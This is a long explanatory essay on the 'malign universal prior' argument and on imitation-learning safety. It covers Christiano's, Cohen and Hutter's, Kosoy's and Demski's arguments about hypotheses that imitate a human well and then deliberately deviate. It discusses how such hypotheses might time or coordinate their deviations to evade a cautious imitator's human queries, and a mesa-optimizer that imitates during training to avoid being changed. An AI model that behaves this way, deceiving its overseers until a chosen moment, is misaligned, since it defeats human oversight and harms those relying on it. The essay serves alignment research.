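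For the first premise, Mark Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. Programmers have written its rules in as little as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads the output from one cell, for a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. Nobody has shown that any pattern this small leads to intelligent life. But even 1,000 bytes is far less than the 12 terabytes implied by Christiano's guess about the correct model of a human, so the first premise could hold even if these figures are very wrong.

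### Whether the agents would try

The agents would spend resources to influence a world they can never observe. Cohen and Hutter object that such agents would have to be "immune to concerns of futility, unverifiability, and expense". In the discussion below Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Christiano concedes that the agents would never find out whether their efforts worked, but answers that they need not care very much. If a civilization has only a 1% chance of making the attempt, the hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of 100, equivalent to making the program about 7 bits longer.

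The agents also have to guess which part of their world the program reads out. Cohen pointed out that the output instructions are separate from the world's physics, so the agents can't learn them from anything they observe. With 80 instructions and three options for each, there are about 10³⁸ possible sets of instructions. Christiano replied that the agents could write their message in many places at once. He added that an honest hypothesis has the same problem, since only a tiny fraction of the ways to read out a simulated Earth would give the data from one specific camera.

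Different civilizations might also want different things, so that their efforts cancel out. Mark Xu suggests that a hundred of them could avoid this by each acting with probability 1%, each getting a hundredth of the gains on average. One very simple world might also outweigh all the others.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises a different difficulty. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so the simulated agents can only study predictors that use a practical substitute, which would favor fast programs. The agents' own program is slow because it has to simulate a whole world, so it would have little weight in any predictor they can study. One reply is that influencing a process requires less than reproducing it. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government decides whom to trust without building a copy of the government.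 Partial knowledge can therefore be enough to influence a process, but the simulated agents might not have enough of it.

### Whether accurate prediction protects the imitator

A program that predicts correctly for a million steps and then switches to serving a goal seems to need extra code for the switch, which would lower its weight. Mark Xu answers that the program only has to describe a world whose agents plan the switch themselves.

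A reviewer of Mark Xu's post raises a stronger objection, based on the Solomonoff mixture's performance guarantee. Given enough data, the mixture predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Agents who use their influence therefore lose it, because every wrong prediction reduces their weight relative to the true hypothesis.

The mixture bound supports this in the long run, but the errors it allows can come at any time. Giving a probability of one half to something the representative would never do is a KL error of 0.69, so the limit of 13.8 for a prior weight of one in a million allows about 20 such mistakes. Sending the password to a stranger once could be enough. Christiano replied to the reviewer that the agents could save their errors for important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback, or gets it only after the damage is done.

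### Whether the agents outweigh the truth

To describe the representative's emails honestly, a program has to describe a world and then specify where in it someone is typing those emails. The second part may account for most of the program's length. The agents also have to single out this place, but they can ignore nearly all the alternatives because they care only about places where someone bases an important decision on a prior that favors the agents' world. Mark Xu guesses that one in a million to one in a billion worlds use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If so, the agents save 30 to 40 bits. Writers on the subject call most of this saving the anthropic update.

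Cohen and Hutter reply that an honest program can save the same bits without involving any agents. It could model its data as coming from a random important decision in an exploitable world. They consider this much simpler than assuming that intelligent agents chose to broadcast a sample from the same distribution. They add that if the version with agents were simpler, we ought to believe that something like a demon has supplied our own lifetime of observations. However, the honest program has to define "important" and "exploitable" in code, while the agents would work out the definitions for themselves, and nobody knows which approach takes more bits.

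Cole Wyeth, who led the work on grains of truth, used to reject Christiano's argument but partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had assumed that the Solomonoff prior is a correct way to reason, so that if it gives a high probability to being in a simulation, we should too. Wyeth now thinks this is flawed because the prior does not assume that a predictor receives the data. We know that anyone making predictions about our world is part of it, but under this prior the data could just as well come from the inside of a star. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify a computer with sensors, and agents who simulate only decision makers avoid some of those bits.

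Wyeth does not know whether this saving exceeds the cost of describing the agents' world, and lists further obstacles. That world must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other worlds, and the moments at which they intervene must be simple to describe. There are only so many simple descriptions, so such moments become rarer with time, and each one that passes without an intervention is evidence against the hypothesis. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

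In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests removing the agents' advantage with a prior that separates the laws of a world from the rule that turns its state into the predictor's data. The laws would still have to be short, but the rule could be long if it was easy to compute, so an honest hypothesis would no longer lose much weight by specifying where the data come from. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any mistake in such a prior, and that its designers would have to get nearly everything right.

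### Penalizing slow programs

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. In the version Mark Xu describes, the logarithm of the running time is added to the program's length. If a simulated world needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps before its agents have evolved and prepared their output, this adds 332 bits, far more than the 30 or 40 the program might save through the anthropic update. A benign program that simulated our whole universe would have a similar penalty, but one that modeled only the representative would have a very small one.

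*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that this would work, because a malign program would not have to simulate the agents' world step by step. It could reason in general terms about which worlds are likely to contain copies of Earth and what their owners would want, much as people do when they discuss Christiano's argument. A program that reasons this way could be short and fast. A commenter objected that it would still have to work out what the agents would output, which may require simulating them.

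*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that Christiano's argument relies on a limit that no computer can reach, and that polynomial-time approximations "could still be completely fine". But as a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out, simulating our universe takes so much computation that any realistic bound on running time would exclude it too. Bounding running time to exclude malign hypotheses may therefore cause misspecification.

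### What changes when the truth is missing

If the true policy is in the prior, no other hypothesis can keep a predictive advantage over it. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues, the probability that another hypothesis's odds relative to the true policy ever rise by a factor of K is at most 1/K. A malign hypothesis can keep its initial odds by making the same predictions as the true policy, but it can increase them only by chance.

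Realizability does not remove malign hypotheses. If they start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the true hypothesis's weight and make the same predictions, they still have 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight after a billion steps. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano assigned significant probability to a ratio at least that large. If the imitator queries the human when hypotheses disagree, the number of queries depends on the same ratio.

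If the hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth, a malign hypothesis may predict better than every benign one. The log odds then shift toward it by an average of the difference between its KL error and that of the best benign hypothesis per step. Suppose its prior weight is smaller than the best benign hypothesis's by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, a handicap of 100 bits, or 69.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it predicts better by 0.001 nats per step, it catches up after about 69,300 steps, though chance might shift this by some 12,000 steps either way. If each token counts as a step and an email reply has 200 tokens, that is only about 350 replies.

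A larger handicap only delays this. With a gain of 0.001 nats per token, a malign hypothesis would make up for a million extra bytes of program after about 5.5 billion tokens, and for nearly two gigabytes after ten trillion.

The advantage can come from something trivial. Suppose the representative refers discount requests to a manager with probability 0.1, except in the last days of each quarter, when a tenth of the requests arrive and the probability is 0.2. Every benign hypothesis uses one fixed probability, and the best choice, 0.11, has an average KL error of 0.0039 nats per request. A malign hypothesis that contains a capable reasoner uses the date to predict the right probability every time, so it makes up a handicap of 100 bits after about 17,800 requests. By then it also controls the prediction about the password, although none of the evidence in its favor concerns passwords.

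*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, gives an example of the problem. A learner watches a sequence of bits and models the odd-numbered bits as fair coin tosses, but only a third of them are 1s. One hypothesis follows the right rule for the even-numbered bits and treats the odd ones as fair tosses. A rival hypothesis that uses the true frequency of the odd bits gains an average of 0.057 nats on each, and makes up a 100-bit deficit after about 1,200 of them. The rival's predictions about the even bits can then be arbitrary.

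Kosoy's remedy, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to be a set of distributions instead of a single one. A hypothesis can then specify the rule for the even bits and leave the odd bits open, so it is not judged against other hypotheses on bits it does not predict. Christiano was fairly unsure whether this would work for imitation.

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that misspecification is central to the problem, because a real predictor cannot simulate the worlds in question precisely. The Solomonoff prior has unlimited computation, so focusing on it hides this limitation and makes the problem look peculiar to that prior. Kosoy expects the problem in any system that prefers simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as being directly about its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what kinds of worlds would simulate it. Such systems might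 include neural networks. Kosoy supports this with a story about a summoned being who concludes that it lives in a simulation, and leaves the mathematics for later.

### Is the honest part simpler than the whole?

A malign hypothesis that predicts the representative well must contain a part that makes the predictions. If that part is also in the class as a separate hypothesis, a benign hypothesis predicts just as well and the gain of 0.001 nats per step disappears. Then only the prior weights matter, and Cohen and Christiano disagreed about these in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

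In Cohen's view, a malign hypothesis must work out what the person would do and also decide when and how to deviate. An honest model has only the first task, so Cohen estimated that it needs a program with fewer bits and therefore starts with more weight.

Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole. For example, a few lines of code can compute a billion digits of pi, store them in a table and look up any digit on request. The table is part of what the program uses, but written out it would be far longer than the code. Similarly, a short program might run a process that writes a detailed model of a human, then run that model. The model is the honest part, and as a separate program it could be much longer than the program that produced it.

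An honest program can also use the few lines that compute the table. Christiano expected this answer and called it the main point of disagreement. In the pi example, the lines that compute the table do nothing else, but the process that produces a malign hypothesis's model of the human may be a civilization with plans. An honest program would then need a short way to specify "their best model of this person, before they tamper with it". Christiano said that if someone could show this is always possible, developers could use the simplest model without further protection. Cohen agreed, called this the more likely case, and described the work on cautious imitators as a precaution in case it is false.

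If the honest and malign models are each about a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits is only one part in ten billion, but it changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Christiano thought it would be surprising if the shortest honest and malign models were closer in length than that. Even if Cohen is right about which is usually shorter, a guarantee would need a bound on the difference, and neither he nor Christiano offered one.

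Whether a malign hypothesis could capture an imitator also depends on the hypothesis class. If the class contains all programs, it always contains the malign program's honest part as a separate program, however long, so a malign hypothesis cannot have a lasting predictive advantage over every benign one. If program length is limited, the compact malign program may fit in the class while the written-out honest part does not. A limit on running time instead favors the honest part, because the malign program has to produce that part before using it and so takes longer. A neural network has a fixed number of weights and usually a fixed amount of computation per token, so both limits apply, and we cannot tell from this reasoning alone which matters more.

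One commenter below Wyeth's post considered a prior with both limits safe, because a version of the mixture bound still holds relative to the best program within those limits. Another replied that a malign program can satisfy the same bound, because it can wait for the right moment to make its one deliberate mistake and still have a tiny average error.

### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter start from how people behave. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation on both counts. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably not do this.

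Much of this argument still holds under misspecification if the imitator's errors are random. A poor model of a sales representative sends odd emails, but taking over the world would require a long series of highly competent actions that no demonstrator has shown, and random error is very unlikely to produce one. A malign hypothesis removes this protection because its errors are competent and not random. It also imitates the demonstrator well until it deviates.

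The guarantee for behavior cloning is little help at such low probabilities. It bounds the chance that the imitator does something the demonstrator would never do by h². Getting this bound below one in a billion takes about 37 billion demonstrations, even under realizability, if there are a million policies and the guarantee is allowed a 1% chance of failing. If the best policy in the class has an h² of 0.001, no amount of data can bring the bound that low.

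So the case depends on whether Cohen and Hutter can rule out malign hypotheses, and they answer six arguments for taking these hypotheses seriously. Their replies to two of the arguments, both from Eliezer Yudkowsky, do not need realizability. In one, Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to, so some part of the imitator will pursue accuracy as a goal and may seek control over humanity to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside the computer. A model in which the choices affect nothing else fits everything the part has observed, and is simpler than a model that includes effects on the outside world.

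Yudkowsky also argues that an imitator able to reproduce human planning must contain an ability to plan, which will find that controlling people is useful. The reply is that a planning routine returns a plan but does not carry it out. To predict how someone would get computers manufactured, the routine might list the emails to send and the payments to make, but it would not send the emails or make the payments.

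David Krueger suggested that "do this optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "do this as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that the two descriptions fit the data differently, because no person has ever planned so thoroughly that they took over the world before doing a task. They expect an advanced learner to find a slightly different explanation if it fits better. This reply requires the better explanation to be in the hypothesis class. If the class contained near-perfect planners but nothing with a person's particular limitations, one of those planners might be the closest match.

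In a story by Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to believe it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence and acts accordingly. The first part of the reply is that "people on Earth wrote this" explains the data better because it is true. This assumes that the true explanation is available to the learner. The second part is that a human author cannot write a plan that would really take over the world, so an imitator of that author would not produce one either. This requires only that the imitator be no more capable than the author. It can differ from the author in other ways.

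Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a network that contains an agent with its own goal. The agent imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would believe in a world that continues after the current calculation, since its task doesn't require this belief. They also argue that during training the agent's only useful contribution is to approve the output of the part of the network that predicts the human. A constant "yes" would do just as well, so training should gradually put the agent's weights to better use. They admit the argument is less clear when different parts of a network share weights.

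It also assumes that the part that predicts the human would do so equally well without the agent. In a misspecified network, that part may make systematic errors that a capable agent could correct. Those corrections would lower the log loss, so training would tend to preserve the agent.

Their reply to Christiano has a similar weakness. It requires the class to contain an honest hypothesis that predicts as well as the simulated agents do, though not the exact truth. If the best honest hypothesis is 100 bits simpler but predicts worse by 0.001 nats per token, its simplicity protects the imitator for only a few hundred emails.

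## Whether disagreement between hypotheses exposes the malign ones

The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues queries the human when its top hypotheses disagree, so it does not need to know which of them are malign. Suppose one honest hypothesis in the group always predicts the sales representative correctly. If a malign one predicts that the representative would send a stranger the server password, the imitator queries the representative, and the answer rules out the malign hypothesis. A malign hypothesis can therefore only agree with the honest one or trigger a query.

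In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), the alignment researcher Abram Demski calls the general method the consensus algorithm. It protects the company only if the representative can answer every query and an honest hypothesis stays in the group.

### How many queries it takes

In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case that requires a great many queries. It has N hypotheses about a deterministic human, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. All N − 1 false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action on one decision, while on each of the other decisions only one hypothesis, a false one, is wrong.

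At every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The dissenter is usually wrong, but on one decision it alone is right. The imitator cannot tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to keep asking until the human contradicts the majority. With a thousand hypotheses of equal prior weight, this takes about 500 queries on average and 999 at worst. The number of queries is therefore of order 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, whereas the mixture bound, log(1/w), is only 6.9 in this case. If w is 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, as Christiano guesses, making on the order of 1/w queries is infeasible.

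Kosoy replied with an algorithm that does much better if most of the false hypotheses are merely wrong and not malign. It assumes two possible actions and hypotheses that never randomize. The designers also need to know two limits in advance. The malign hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε, and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ.
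2. At each decision, add up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each action.
3. If the hypotheses all predict the same action, or if one action leads by more than ε, take that action.
4. Otherwise, query the human and discard every hypothesis that predicted wrongly.

A lead of more than ε cannot come from the malign hypotheses alone, so the same action would still lead without them. Kosoy assumes that following the non-malign hypotheses in this way is safe. This assumption could be false, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis, as in the earlier example of the price quote and the invoice.

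The imitator makes a query only when the weights of the two sides differ by at most ε. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, each answer removes nearly half of it, so about log₂(1/ε) queries reduce it to 2ε. Each later query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, so there are at most 2ε/δ of these queries. Leaving out the factor of 2, the total is about log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

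| Malign weight ε | True weight δ | log₂(1/ε) | ε/δ | Queries | 1/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 999 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 30 | 1,024 | 1,054 | 10¹² |
| 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 900 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |

The first row is Christiano's case with a thousand hypotheses. Malign hypotheses have nearly all the weight, so the algorithm saves nothing. In the next two rows the truth has much less weight, but the imitator needs few queries because the malign hypotheses have little weight too. In the last row the malign hypotheses outweigh the truth by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and at a thousand emails a day the queries would take more than 10²⁴ years. If ε is smaller than δ, the first step removes every malign hypothesis.

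Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and humans whose behavior never varies. When behavior does vary, a malign hypothesis can shift probabilities slightly instead of predicting a plainly wrong action, and Christiano expected the number of queries to be about (ε/δ)², which would be about a million in the third row. Nobody in the discussion proved this estimate, and Cohen warned that extending the result from fixed to random behavior may not be easy, because probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum. Computing time is also a problem, because this algorithm may have to run about ε/δ hypotheses for every email, whereas an efficient learning algorithm probably runs one hypothesis most of the time.

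### Would malign hypotheses take turns?

Christiano thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, for the reasons given in the previous section. Cohen was less worried, because a large malign weight may not take many queries to expose. One query is enough to expose a single malign hypothesis, even if it has a million times the weight of the truth. Christiano replied that a large weight usually means a large number of hypotheses. If the shortest malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding the malign one with up to 100 meaningless bits gives about 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs no longer than the honest one.

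The number of queries then depends on when the malign hypotheses deviate. A thousand that deviate at different moments require a thousand queries, but if they all deviate on the same ten occasions, ten queries are enough. Cohen expected them to deviate at the same moments, because some moments are much more valuable than others, whatever an agent wants. Taking turns would help the malign hypotheses as a group by wearing out the human. But an agent that gave up a valuable moment to do this would lose out while the others gained, and Cohen saw no reason why any agent would agree to that.

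Christiano argued that self-interest alone would lead malign hypotheses to deviate at different times. Deviating is pointless when a query is certain, so a competent agent would avoid moments when many others deviate. Suppose the human will answer at most a billion queries and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses. Then at some of the two billion best opportunities to deviate, the chance of a query must be at most one half. An agent that deviated at one of these could expect to do at least half the harm possible there.

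Cohen objected that the imitator asks the human whenever the consulted hypotheses disagree, rather than choosing in advance when to ask, so a malign hypothesis can't deviate unchecked as long as an honest one is among them. Cohen argued that the malign agents could only wait for the operators to raise α, the threshold for the top set, to save themselves trouble. Cohen also cared about the long-run share of steps that need a query, not the total number of queries. Cohen's and Christiano's arguments seem compatible to me only if Cohen's applies while the human keeps answering and Christiano's applies once the human runs out of patience.

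Evan Hubinger suggested that malign hypotheses might imitate perfectly until the honest ones had dropped out of the top set, then all deviate at once. Cohen doubted that they could sustain this cooperation, because they cannot influence one another and any that deviated early would benefit just as much from the others' restraint. Hubinger answered that programs that cooperate regardless also exist. Another commenter added that an agent might prefer a takeover by some other malign hypothesis to no takeover at all. Under realizability, such coordination achieves little, because the chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the top set is at most α/w.

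### When every honest hypothesis is wrong somewhere

That limit no longer applies without realizability. Demski objects that the consensus algorithm needs an honest hypothesis that always predicts at least as well as every malign one, and that the world is too complex for any realistic hypothesis to be right about everything. Even if a person had only 100 neurons, each with ten meaningfully different settings, an exact copy would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates.

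An honest hypothesis that is very good but imperfect can become less probable than a malign one through an unlucky run of queries. Suppose there are two possible replies to each query. Honest hypothesis A assigns the representative's actual reply probability 1 for refund requests and 1/2 for complaints about late deliveries, while malign hypothesis M does the reverse. Each refund request then doubles the odds of A over M, and each complaint halves them.

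If the two start with equal weight and a courier strike fills the inbox with complaints, ten queries reduce A's weight to 1 in 1,025, which removes A from the top set when α is 0.001. No hypothesis is then left to disagree with M, so the imitator will send out the password as soon as M predicts it. Even without a strike, if both topics are equally common, one hypothesis drops out after 100 queries on average, and it is as likely to be A as M.

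Cohen replied that the example should treat honest and malign hypotheses alike. If realistic honest hypotheses cover only some topics, so do realistic malign ones, and for every malign hypothesis that covers late deliveries there should be an honest one that does too. The outcome would then still depend on the relative weight of honest and malign hypotheses. An intelligent system could also combine two hypotheses that cover different topics into one that covers both.

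Demski's deeper worry was that the posterior need not settle when the true hypothesis is missing. Hypotheses can keep overtaking one another forever, by unbounded margins, so no fixed α is low enough. Cohen granted this for an infinite lifetime but was assuming a finite one, in which some honest hypothesis will be the best at the end. Cohen argued that a hypothesis can hardly recover from a vanishingly small weight, so this one cannot have fallen too far, and the designers can set α below its lowest weight. Demski was unsure what to make of this and asked for more detail.

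The reply works only if the best honest hypothesis ends up ranked near the top of all the hypotheses, including the malign ones. If a malign hypothesis predicts better by 0.001 nats per token, as in the previous section, the honest one falls further behind for as long as the imitator keeps learning.

The designers also need to know how far the honest hypothesis, A, might fall behind M before it recovers. Over 10,000 queries, A could fall behind by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ and still finish level with M. If the topics arrive at random, A stays within a factor of 2²⁵⁸ with 99% probability, which would require an α of about 2⁻²⁵⁸. But a threshold that low keeps far more malign hypotheses in the top set, and each can trigger queries.

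The imitator must also find the honest hypothesis. Cohen acknowledged that an efficient search might find the malign hypothesis that models late deliveries but miss its honest counterpart. Finally, the honest hypothesis must not make harmful mistakes, because a malign one could wait for a request on which both predict the same harmful reply.

With neural networks, engineers would probably train several and require them to agree. If each network had an independent 10% chance of being honest, 44 of them would give a 99% chance that at least one is. At 0.01% each, it would take about 46,000 networks, and every one would have to process every email. Demski doubts that the chances are independent, since a training method that produces one malign network will probably produce others. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks trained the same way behave alike, and that larger ones may do so even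 more. Kosoy suggested adding noise to the training or evolving a varied population of networks, but offered no formal guarantee.

Demski considers it an even bigger problem that malign hypotheses can control when the imitator queries the human. For example, a car might hand over to its driver just as it has to swerve. Cohen answered that the driver could get a few seconds' warning, and that a malign hypothesis can force only one such query before the answer rules it out. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, which Cohen did not think was enough to be dangerous. Engineers cannot avoid the problem by keeping the system in a safe place until the queries stop because, as Demski notes, no computable function of two programs' length bounds how long they can agree before they differ.

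### Hypotheses that describe only part of a person

In the example with late deliveries, A loses its place over a topic that has nothing to do with passwords. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is meant to avoid this, because its hypotheses, which are sets of distributions, can leave such topics open. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution belongs to its set. Two such hypotheses about the representative might be:

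- The representative never sends anyone a password.
- The representative refers between 10% and 20% of discount requests to a manager.

The first set contains every policy that keeps passwords secret, even if it is strange in other ways. Both hypotheses can be true at once, and neither requires a model of how the representative words an email. Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) calls this setting "partially realizable" because some partial description must still be exactly true.

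Kosoy proved that for any list of such hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every true hypothesis on the list, though in a weaker sense than total variation distance. The proof treats the forecast as the odds in a betting market. The forecaster sets the odds so that the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. Each hypothesis has gamblers who profit if it is true and the forecast contradicts it. If the forecast kept giving the password a 30% chance of being sent, a gambler could bet against it every time and win without limit. The forecast must therefore eventually stop contradicting the true hypothesis.

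A malign hypothesis that predicts referrals better than any honest one can no longer control the forecast about passwords indefinitely, but this theorem does not limit how long the forecast takes to converge. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) limits the forecast's total error for finite classes of hypotheses. Its Robust Universal Estimator is also a betting market. The error at each step is the squared Hellinger distance (h², as defined earlier) from the estimator's forecast to the nearest distribution that the true hypothesis allows. For a million hypotheses, and allowing a 1% chance that the bound fails, these errors add up to at most 38 over any number of steps.

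This result is the closest to an imitation guarantee, and it is almost as strong as the bound for an ordinary Bayesian mixture under realizability. It also has the same weakness, since a completely wrong forecast has an h² of 2 and the bound allows 19 of them. The bound protects the company only against events that some true hypothesis in the class rules out, so the forecast need not resemble the representative on anything the true hypotheses leave open. For example, a forecaster that predicts a 15% referral rate every day of the year satisfies the second hypothesis perfectly, even if the representative's rate rises at the end of each quarter.

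A cautious imitator would also need to know which actions the human might take. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that predict a set of possible outcomes. A prediction is correct if it contains the outcome that occurs and no outcome that the true hypothesis forbids. Depending on the hypothesis class, the best bound a learner can guarantee on its mistakes over N steps is either constant, roughly √N, or proportional to N.

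Partial hypotheses can make the learner's task much harder. Suppose each of a thousand hypotheses names a different kind of request that the representative always refuses, and makes no prediction about the other 999. A refusal reveals little, because the representative may also refuse requests of the other kinds. Kosoy proved that such a class can force 999 mistakes, whereas a thousand ordinary hypotheses, which each predict a single outcome, can force at most about ten. The bound is proportional to the number of hypotheses, as in Christiano's case, and the theorem still assumes that one of them is true.

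Most other results concern learners that earn rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a setting in which the learner chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The learner's regret is the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees for the best action, minus the reward the learner gets. Appel and Kosoy extended this to reinforcement learning, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

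*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which the possible outcomes form a ball. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. The first version had a bound of order T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved. Over 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bound from about 460 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, as the probabilities of three or more possible replies naturally do.

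Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the state does not change. It had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment where some probabilities were unknowable. None of these reward results limits how far a learner's behavior can depart from a person's. A critical review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", although its author thinks the theory may be a step in the right direction.

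### Prediction without a true hypothesis

Logical induction does not require any hypothesis, even a partial one, to be true. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including statements about what a program will output. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The only requirement on the prices is that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits.

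Kosoy's 2017 forecaster applies the same principle to observations, so we can illustrate it with emails. Suppose a share in "the representative will refer this request" always costs $0.11, but at the end of each quarter the representative refers 20% of requests. A trader who buys one share for each end-of-quarter request gains $0.09 on average, and their profits would grow without limit. The price therefore has to change, even though the trader knows nothing else about the representative. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, argues more generally that prices must come to reflect any pattern that a polynomial-time method can identify.

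Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that, in the limit, a logical inductor does at least as well as the Solomonoff mixture, up to a constant factor in the probabilities. But they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses computing power inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges.

The criterion also guarantees very little about any particular moment. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on a finite number of days. An inductor that predicted the release of the password on a thousand chosen days would still satisfy the criterion. Since a representative writes only a finite number of emails, the criterion alone does not protect any of them. A malign trader could make money by predicting routine emails well, then spend it on distorting one important price.

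Demski accepts logical induction as a theoretical answer to the realizability problem, although it needs an unrealistic amount of computation. Demski thinks logical induction and infra-Bayesianism could both improve on the Bayesian approach, but remains wary of combining either with a consensus algorithm. The main worry is still that malign hypotheses could control when the human is queried.

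## Human demonstrators who change over time

The guarantee for behavior cloning assumes that a single policy produced every recorded correspondence. A sales representative could violate this assumption by learning more about the product, tiring of the job or handing it over to a successor. Some apparent changes don't violate it, because a fixed policy can respond differently to different histories.

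### Three ways to change

Suppose half of all clients automatically get a free month when they sign up. The representative later offers a free month to the other half, so every client gets exactly one. To someone who sees only the latest email, the representative seems to treat identical requests differently. If an imitator also sees only the latest email, half of the clients will end up with no free months or two, regardless of how often it offers one. This example adapts a construction from *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025).

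This representative's policy never changes if the whole history counts as the state, which is how Cohen and colleagues define policies. Each client starts a new thread, so the recorded correspondences can still be independent samples from one policy.

A policy that drifts with the date breaks this assumption. Suppose the share of discount requests that the representative refers to a manager rises steadily from 10% to 20% over a year. The same thread is then more likely to be referred in December than in January. Behavior cloning on the whole year's record learns a rate of about 15%, and more recordings from the same year only make that estimate more precise.

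A successor breaks the assumption more abruptly and may differ from the representative in every respect. *Learning When to Stop* covers a related case, where different experts act in the training and test environments. Changes that the imitator causes raise further problems.

Cohen and colleagues avoid assuming independent correspondences by treating all past events as one long history. The length of that history gives the current step, so "refer 10% of requests until step 5,000 and 20% afterwards" is a single fixed policy. Drift then becomes a question of realizability, namely whether the class contains this policy and how much prior weight the policy has.

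### What each switch costs

We can build such a class by letting the imitator consider sequences of policies instead of single ones. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed an algorithm called Fixed Share for this purpose. It starts with equal weights on k policies and does two things after each observed reply:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. Take a small fraction c of every policy's weight and divide the total equally among all k policies.

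Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, describe this as a Bayesian mixture over sequences of policies. Under its prior, the demonstrator keeps the current policy at each step with probability 1 − c and otherwise draws a new one at random. With a million policies, the algorithm stores only a million weights, even though the number of possible sequences can be far larger.

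The mixture bound now applies to the sequence that the representative actually follows. With 10 switches in 10,000 steps, the sequence has 11 blocks, and its prior weight is at least (1/k)¹¹ × c¹⁰ × (1 − c)⁹⁹⁸⁹. The total KL error is therefore at most

11 log k + 10 log(1/c) + 9,989 log(1/(1 − c)).

For a million policies and c at 0.001, the three terms are 152, 69 and 10, for a total of 231 nats. If the representative never changed, the bound for an ordinary mixture would be 13.8 nats. Each switch adds about 21.7 nats, 13.8 for identifying the new policy and the rest for the timing. The expected number of replies with an error of at least 0.1 can be as high as 2,310, compared with 138 for a representative who never changes.

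The designers have to guess c in advance. If they set it ten times too high, the bound rises from 231 to 298, and if they set it ten times too low, it rises to 245. Koolen and de Rooij also describe variants that need no guess and have only slightly worse bounds. No choice of c helps if the representative changes too often. With two possible replies, giving each a probability of one half results in a log loss of 6,931 nats over 10,000 steps, and the bound exceeds that at about 380 switches.

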